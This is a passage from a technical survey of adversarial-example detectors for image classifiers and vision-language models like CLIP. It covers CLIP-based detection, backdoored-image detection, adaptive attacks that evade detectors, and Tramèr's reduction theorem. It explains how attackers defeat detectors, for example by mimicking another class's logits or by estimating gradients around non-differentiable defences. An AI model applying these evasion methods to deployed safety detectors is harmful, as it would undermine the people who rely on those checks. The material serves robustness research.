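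The *BlackMirror* detector compares details of the picture and the prompt instead of using a single score. It checks which objects appear in only one of the two, then generates more pictures to see whether the mismatch persists. On average, it found 95.4% of backdoored pictures with a false positive rate of 15.1%, while the CLIP baseline found 71.9% with a false positive rate of 42.5%. A class label offers fewer details to compare than a prompt, though VDC's questions about each label follow a similar idea.

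### Asking CLIP about noise

Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, use CLIP's text scores without looking at the label. Their detector, A4D, compares the image with ten prompts, including "An image with noise", "An image with adversarial perturbations" and "An image that contains tampering". It works in three steps:

1. Compute the ten similarities for 200 clean images and put them on a common scale.
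2. Find the combination of the ten that varies most among these images (their first principal component).
3. Compute the same combination for each new image and use the result as the suspicion score.

The tests used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and StreetSurfaceVis, a set of road photographs published after CLIP, so CLIP cannot have trained on it. The attacks targeted four classifiers. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except for C&W and DeepFool, which search for changes that are small overall. The table gives A4D's AUROC for each attack, including the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD.

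| Attack | Wide ResNet | ResNet34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.64% | 94.70% | 99.24% | 93.80% |
| PGD | 99.67% | 98.01% | 98.16% | 95.38% |
| AutoAttack | 99.75% | 96.79% | 98.39% | 97.87% |
| BIM | 99.44% | 96.27% | 97.76% | 83.18% |
| Square | 93.61% | 95.57% | 97.84% | 98.24% |
| C&W | 78.03% | 86.27% | 77.31% | 62.83% |
| DeepFool | 77.55% | 85.64% | 78.62% | 63.47% |

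These are high figures for a detector that uses no information about the target classifier. But a simple wavelet estimate of the noise in an image, which uses no text, also reached 99.64% for FGSM and 97.43% for PGD on Wide ResNet. Attacks at 8/255 apparently leave enough visible noise for much simpler tools to detect them. The wavelet method was no better than guessing on C&W and DeepFool, so A4D does improve on it for those attacks.

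Krakover and colleagues say the method is weak against C&W and DeepFool because these attacks mostly change pixels along the edges of objects, while the other attacks add something closer to random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. The wording of the prompts also matters. "An image with noise" separates clean from altered images for most attacks, but "A noisy image" hardly separates them. They chose the prompts by hand according to performance on validation images and used adversarial examples to compare ways of combining the similarities, so attacks influenced the method's design even though it doesn't need them to run.

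A4D's score doesn't depend on the label the classifier assigned, so it does not test the dependency between an image and its label. In the ideal case, the ten similarities estimate the PMI between the image and statements about its quality. A4D would pass an unaltered cat photo that the classifier mislabels as a dog, and it might flag a grainy photo that has the right label. The legitimate images in the AUROC test were all clean, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary camera noise would cause a false alarm.

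A label check might help where A4D is weak, against C&W and DeepFool. These attacks leave most of the original content intact, so CLIP has a good chance of still recognizing the cat. The rule closest to a dependency score also did well against C&W in the deep Bayes tests.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) describe a later detector that relies less on labels in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. They consider attacks in which a CLIP-style model is itself the target classifier, and warn that such an attack can leave the image's similarities to texts looking plausible. Their detector therefore compares the image with many general prompts from seven categories, none of them tied to the class names. It measures how the similarities are distributed, whether related prompts get similar scores, how far the pattern departs from that of clean images and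 how much it changes when the image is slightly transformed. A small network trained on clean and adversarial images uses these measurements to decide whether the image is adversarial. The detector kept much of its performance on attacks that were not in its training data.

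## Tests against attackers who target the detector

Most of the detectors described so far were tested against attackers who didn't know about the detector. An adaptive attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector with a single change to the input.

For an image x and a perturbation budget ε, the attacker looks for a wrong label t and an altered image x′ such that

- the size of the change, ‖x′ − x‖, is at most ε,
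- the target classifier labels x′ as t, and
- the estimated dependency r̂(x′,t) is at least τ, the detector's threshold for t.

Any image that meets these conditions would also fool the classifier without the detector, so the detector can only reduce the attacker's options. It makes the attack impossible only if no such image exists for any wrong label. With ten classes, the attacker can try nine wrong labels and needs only one to work.

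### Why a learned score is exposed

Training a neural estimator involves calculating how each of its weights affects the score. The same calculation gives the effect of each pixel. An attacker with a copy of the estimator can therefore raise the score for "dog" in the same way as the classifier's probability of "dog", and can raise both at once. If the estimator is effectively a second classifier, the attacker must make two classifiers give the same wrong label.

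An altered input can pass the detector even if the estimator gives another label a higher probability. In the earlier example, the threshold for "dog" was 2.1 and an altered cat picture scored 0.3. If the scores are accurate and there are ten equally common classes, these correspond to probabilities of 21% and 3%. The attacker only has to raise the estimator's probability for "dog" to 21%, and its probability for "cat" may still be far higher.

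The defender hopes that the attacker's two goals, fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, conflict. If the estimator relies on different features than the classifier does, changing both sets may take more than the perturbation budget allows. Only testing can settle whether this happens in practice.

### Ten detectors from 2016 and 2017

In the best-known test of this kind, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they examined. They measured how much more an attack had to change the input, on average, to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

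| Detector | Data | Average change without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detection network that uses internal layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density for the assigned class | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Uncertainty when parts of the network are switched off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

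Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector is the closest of these to a dependency score, because it compares the image's features with those of training images that have the assigned label. Carlini and Wagner did not need to target it on CIFAR-10, because the altered image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell for 92.4% of images under a C&W attack, so the result probably depends on the network and the attack's settings.

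On MNIST, the detector caught attacks made without knowledge of it. The adaptive attack still succeeded when the altered digit had to have a higher density than half of the training images, although the changes were large enough that people could begin to notice them. The attack also worked without the defender's data, using changes of the same size, when the density was estimated from a separate 5% of the training set.

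Feinman and colleagues' results suggested that an attack on the classifier already raises a dependency score computed from the same densities. Evading that score may therefore take the attacker very little extra effort.

Detectors that used a second neural network were the least effective. The first two in the table caught at least 98% of unaware C&W attacks on MNIST, but adaptive attacks evaded them every time with changes only 10% to 13% larger than those of the unaware attacks. The comparison with a dependency estimator is indirect, because these networks learned from examples of attacks, whereas the estimator learns from real and shuffled pairs. But Carlini and Wagner describe a general weakness, which is that an attack that can fool one network can probably fool two.

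Keeping the detector secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, built one defended network on each half, and attacked one network with access only to the other. Against the detector with an extra class, 98% of these attacks succeeded. The average change to the input was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an undefended network.

The tests also show that a weak attack can easily make a detector look strong. The uncertainty detector caught 60% of the altered images from the first attack, but a revised attack that optimized a different quantity succeeded 98% of the time.

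### Thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some test against an adaptive attacker. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from three leading conferences. Most of the papers proposing these defences had included an adaptive attack, but it was often designed for an earlier defence.

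One of the thirteen defenses, *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change unusually. Its reported detection rate was 71.4% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The test works against standard attacks because they leave images either very close to the boundary between two classes or with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead produced altered images whose logits resembled those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of their final attacks.

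The same strategy threatens a dependency detector. If the estimator computes the same features for an altered cat picture as for a real dog photo, it also gives both the same estimated dependency with "dog", and no threshold can separate them. An adversarially trained estimator might resist better, since Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that imitating another class's logits is hard in such a network. However, it would disagree more with the target classifier on clean images.

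The thirteen defenses also include the deep Bayes classifiers of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma. Tramèr and colleagues tested the most robust design with the divergence rule, the rejection rule closest to a dependency score. They allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Result | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy when the attack targets only the classifier | below 5% | below 5% |
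| Share of those attacks that the divergence rule caught | 20% | 10% |
| Success rate of attacks on classifier and detector together | about 90% | 100% |

The middle row is perhaps the most damaging. These attacks targeted only the classifier, as in the original tests, where the divergence rule caught more than 90% of PGD attacks on similar classifiers. That high detection rate depended on the particular attacks used and disappeared when a better attack on the classifier replaced them.

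The classifier calculates each label's score from four terms, a combination that standard attacks have trouble optimizing. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the terms differed much between labels, so an attack could concentrate on it. The CIFAR-10 version is also weak because it models features from VGG, an ordinary network. If an alteration gives an image the VGG features of another class, the generative model cannot detect the change.

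The lower success rate on MNIST is partly due to the classifier's randomness. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted the same unaltered digit repeatedly, the classifier mislabelled it 5% to 10% of the time. When they fixed the randomness, the attack succeeded on every image.

A defender might try to make the score hard to differentiate, so that gradients no longer help an attacker. One of the thirteen defences did this with a network whose output jumps after tiny changes to the input. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the general slope from many nearby points and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

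### Can a good generative model guarantee detection?

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) proves that detection is not guaranteed even when a model of p(x,y) is close to the true distribution. The paper does not give another condition that would guarantee it.

Their proof constructs a counterexample in many dimensions. Nearly all members of class 0 lie in a thin shell around a ball, and nearly all members of class 1 lie in another shell further out. A few members of both classes lie inside the ball, most of them from class 0. The model matches class 1 exactly, but it spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and its shell.

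In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the evenly spread model puts almost none of class 0 inside. One example uses 200 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 and a shell 0.1 thick. The classes are equally common, and the ball contains 0.1% of class 0 and 0.001% of class 1.

| Region | Share of all data | True probability of class 0 | Model's probability of class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
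| Thin shell | 49.95% | 100% | 100% |
| Ball | 0.05% | 99% | 0.05% |

The model is excellent by the usual measure, with a KL divergence from the true distribution below 0.01 nats in either direction. Yet an attacker can get almost any member of class 0 labelled "class 1" by moving it inwards by at most 0.1. A likelihood detector will not flag the change, because the model assigns the new position about 1,900 times the probability of the old one.

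In the example, the exact dependency score between inputs inside the ball and class 1 is about 0.02, which would reveal the attack. The model's estimate is 1.999, almost the maximum of 2. This error affects only one in 2,000 natural inputs, but the attacker can move almost half of all inputs into the ball.

The data are artificial, and Fetaya and colleagues point out that the result comes from the geometry of the data, not from a particular learning method. The result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that detection must fail on photographs.

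### What happened on real images

Fetaya and colleagues used flow models, which turn an image into simple random numbers through reversible steps, so the model's likelihood can be calculated exactly. Their best models labelled 99.3% of MNIST and 84.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The detector rejected images with a low p(x).

They adapted two attacks to target the detector as well as the classifier. One was a C&W attack, which follows gradients. The other was the boundary attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the image under attack while keeping the wrong label. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the detector, for each of the two ways of training the model.

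| Adaptive attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 17% and 14% | 6% and 3% |
| Boundary | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack evaded the detector every time, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of clean test images. Testing only C&W would have made the detector look nearly perfect.

To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the likelihood fell sharply between the two originals, and only 0.5% of pairs stayed above the detection threshold at every proportion. On CIFAR-10, all 1,179 pairs did, and the blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than real photographs. The boundary attack could therefore move from one class to another without entering a region that the detector would reject.

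### The case against the likelihood objective

Fetaya and colleagues blame the way such models learn. Training minimizes the average of −log p(x,y), which splits into two parts:

−log p(x,y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

A model that gives all ten classes equal probability loses only log 10, or 2.3 nats, on the second part, while the first part is thousands of nats for a single image. Training therefore rewards getting the background of a cat photo right far more than recognizing the cat. Trained without an additional classification objective, the CIFAR-10 model labelled only 56.8% of test images correctly.

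The imbalance also affects detection. With ten equally common classes, a model can give the right label a probability of 99.999% when the image's log-likelihood is only about 14 nats higher with that label than with any other. The log-likelihoods of ordinary images differ by much more than that. A cat picture paired with "dog" therefore does not have an unusual p(x,y), even if the model is almost certain that the picture shows a cat.

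To check that irrelevant detail was responsible, the researchers put MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still labelled 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods for blended images behaved as they had on CIFAR-10.

This criticism applies much less to pointwise dependency. Its logarithm, PMI, is log p(x|y) − log p(x), so the thousands of nats that describe the background cancel, leaving the 14-nat difference between the labels. A wrong label on a clean image should then be easy to spot. But the networks that Tsai and colleagues train to estimate pointwise dependency resemble the classifiers that adversarial examples fool.

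### MIAED's test against an informed attacker

The mutual-information detector MIAED rejects an image when a small network and the target classifier disagree. It appeared to withstand an adaptive attack by Gao and colleagues, who targeted it together with VGG16 and with ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. They report that the small network kept a high accuracy and the detector remained effective.

An attack evades MIAED only if both networks return the same wrong label. Gao and colleagues describe an attack that combines the logits of the two networks in a weighted sum, converts the sum to probabilities, and lowers the probability of the true label. This attack does not choose a wrong label for both networks to return, or even require both to be wrong.

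Suppose an altered cat picture produces these logits, and the attack weights the networks equally:

| | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target classifier | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Small network | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 6 | 1 |

The combined output is now "dog", so the attack has succeeded, but the small network still outputs "cat" and MIAED rejects the image. The same could happen whenever one network has larger logits or is easier to fool, because the attack can make most of its progress on that network. If the alteration instead changed the small network's output to "bird", both networks would be wrong, but MIAED would still reject the image.

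Adding the logits may often push the networks towards a shared label, so the test has some value. The small network's high accuracy is a real finding about this attack, but one would expect it either from a robust detector or from an attack that acted mainly on the target classifier. A convincing test would try to make both networks agree on each wrong label in turn, and count the attack on an image as successful only when they do.

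Using more networks does not guarantee robustness either. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented a defence that combined many networks, each trained on a different grouping of the classes. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57%, and their attack reduced this to below 5%. They leave open whether rejecting images on which the networks disagree would have helped.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

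Tramèr proved in 2021 that detection cannot be much easier than classification if computing time is unlimited. One can turn a detector that is robust to changes of size ε into a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2 and makes no more errors.

The classifier works as follows:

1. Give the input to the detector. If the detector accepts it, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
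3. If there is none, return a random label.

If the detector is robust on a cat photo x, it accepts x as "cat", and it either labels every image within ε of x "cat" or rejects it. Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered photo, the label must be "cat". If the detector rejects it, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of the altered photo, because x itself is in range. The altered photo is at most ε/2 from x, so the image found is at most ε from x and its label is also "cat".

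Error-correcting codes have the same property, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The reverse also holds for images. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input with a neighbour within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently, but it may also reject many clean images.

The search in step 2 would take far too long for a real network, so nobody can use the theorem to build a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to judge published results. A detector's robust accuracy is at least

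100% − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − classifier's error on clean images

and the theorem turns this into a claim about classification at half the budget. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the implied classifier would have been far more robust than the best known at the time.

| Detector | Budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier there |
|---|---|---|---|
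| Deep Bayes | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | 2.7 (overall size) | at least 43% | 36% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

All three rows are for CIFAR-10. The deep Bayes figure would have been a breakthrough in classification, and Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that the classifier was not robust. But *The Odds are Odd* makes no implausible claim by this measure, and the adaptive attack still reduced its detector's detection rate to zero. The theorem can therefore give a reason to doubt a detector, but it cannot show that the detector is robust.

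MIAED also passes. Its results against PGD on CIFAR-10 and its target classifier's 21.4% error rate on clean images together imply a robust accuracy of at least 40.6%, well below the 79% that the best classifier reached at half the budget.

A dependency detector with better figures would need closer scrutiny. If it caught 95% of the worst attacks at 8/255 with a 5% false positive rate, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images, those results would imply 85% robust accuracy at 4/255. That is six points above the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison, though the method adds only one fairly ordinary network.

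The theorem does not prove the sceptical conclusion, since a slow classifier might be easier to make robust than a fast one. Tramèr accepts that nobody knows whether this is so, but argues that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing time, and the construction needs no extra data. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, closely match the predicted factor of two. The best certified classifier in the comparison reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

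### Diffusion classifiers

Classifiers based on diffusion models, which could also supply a dependency score, are the main reason to think that the generative approach could still work. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, convert a diffusion model's weighted average error in predicting noise for each label, E, into a probability:

p(y|x) ≈ exp(−E_y) / Σ exp(−E_y′)

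Their method also adjusts the image slightly before classifying it, to make it more likely under the model. This takes a lot of computing time for each image, so the method is one attempt to trade computing time for robustness, a trade that Tramèr doubted.

Chen and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 75.67% of CIFAR-10 images altered by several adaptive attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, 4.77 percentage points more than the best adversarially trained model. For kinds of alteration that adversarial training had not covered, the advantage was more than 30 points. They also found that the gradients varied little between runs, which they take as evidence that randomness was not hiding the model's weaknesses.

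Their theoretical argument is less persuasive. They show that an optimal diffusion model would be completely robust under common budgets, but by "optimal" they mean that it has the lowest possible error on both the training and the test images. Such a model in effect already contains every test image and only has to find the nearest one. Fetaya and colleagues' counterexample covers the more realistic case of a model that is only very close to the true distribution.

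Later re-tests have found lower robustness in a related use of diffusion models, purification, which removes noise from an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Chen and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one such defence, DiffPure, from 71.29% to 44.53% at 8/255. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a similar estimate of 45.83% and a later one of 16.8%, obtained after controlling the randomness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that several studies have found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models because it does not get usable gradients through the whole process.

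These results show that robustness figures for diffusion models can fall a long way when the attack improves. They do not refute the 75.67%, because purification still relies on an ordinary classifier at the end and Chen and colleagues gave AutoAttack gradients from adaptive methods. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still counts adversarial robustness among the strengths of diffusion classifiers, but explains why independent checks are difficult. RobustBench, the standard public ranking, excludes defences that use randomness or optimization when classifying an image. Diffusion classifiers also need more computation as the number of classes grows, which limits full tests on ImageNet.

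Building the dependency estimator on a diffusion model's internal features would take less compute. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on such features with the randomness fixed. It withstood small changes to the input better than an ordinary network, but it was not competitive with adversarially trained models on larger ones.

### Detectors that only raise the cost

A detector that a determined attacker can evade may still be useful if it makes attacks larger, slower or less reliable. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness, so an operator who requires all three cannot deploy any current defence.

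The uncertainty detector from 2017 offers the best support for this among the ten that Carlini and Wagner tested. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to change images about five times as much to evade it. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the detector's randomness, which meant that an alteration had to work on many versions of the network. They called it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. The detector made a successful alteration harder to find, but people still could not see the changes to the images.

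Attackers without access to the model may have to build a substitute or submit many trial images, and an operator can investigate a user whose inputs the detector keeps rejecting. Many real attackers also use crude methods, such as cropping and blurring phishing pages. A dependency detector could stop some of these attackers even if it isn't robust in the strict sense, provided its false alarm rate is tolerable.

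Such a claim still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows the detector. For a dependency detector, the test would measure the size of the smallest successful change and the number of attempts needed, each with and without the detector. Forcing the attacker to make a change 10% larger, as the early detection networks did, would hardly justify rejecting one legitimate image in twenty.
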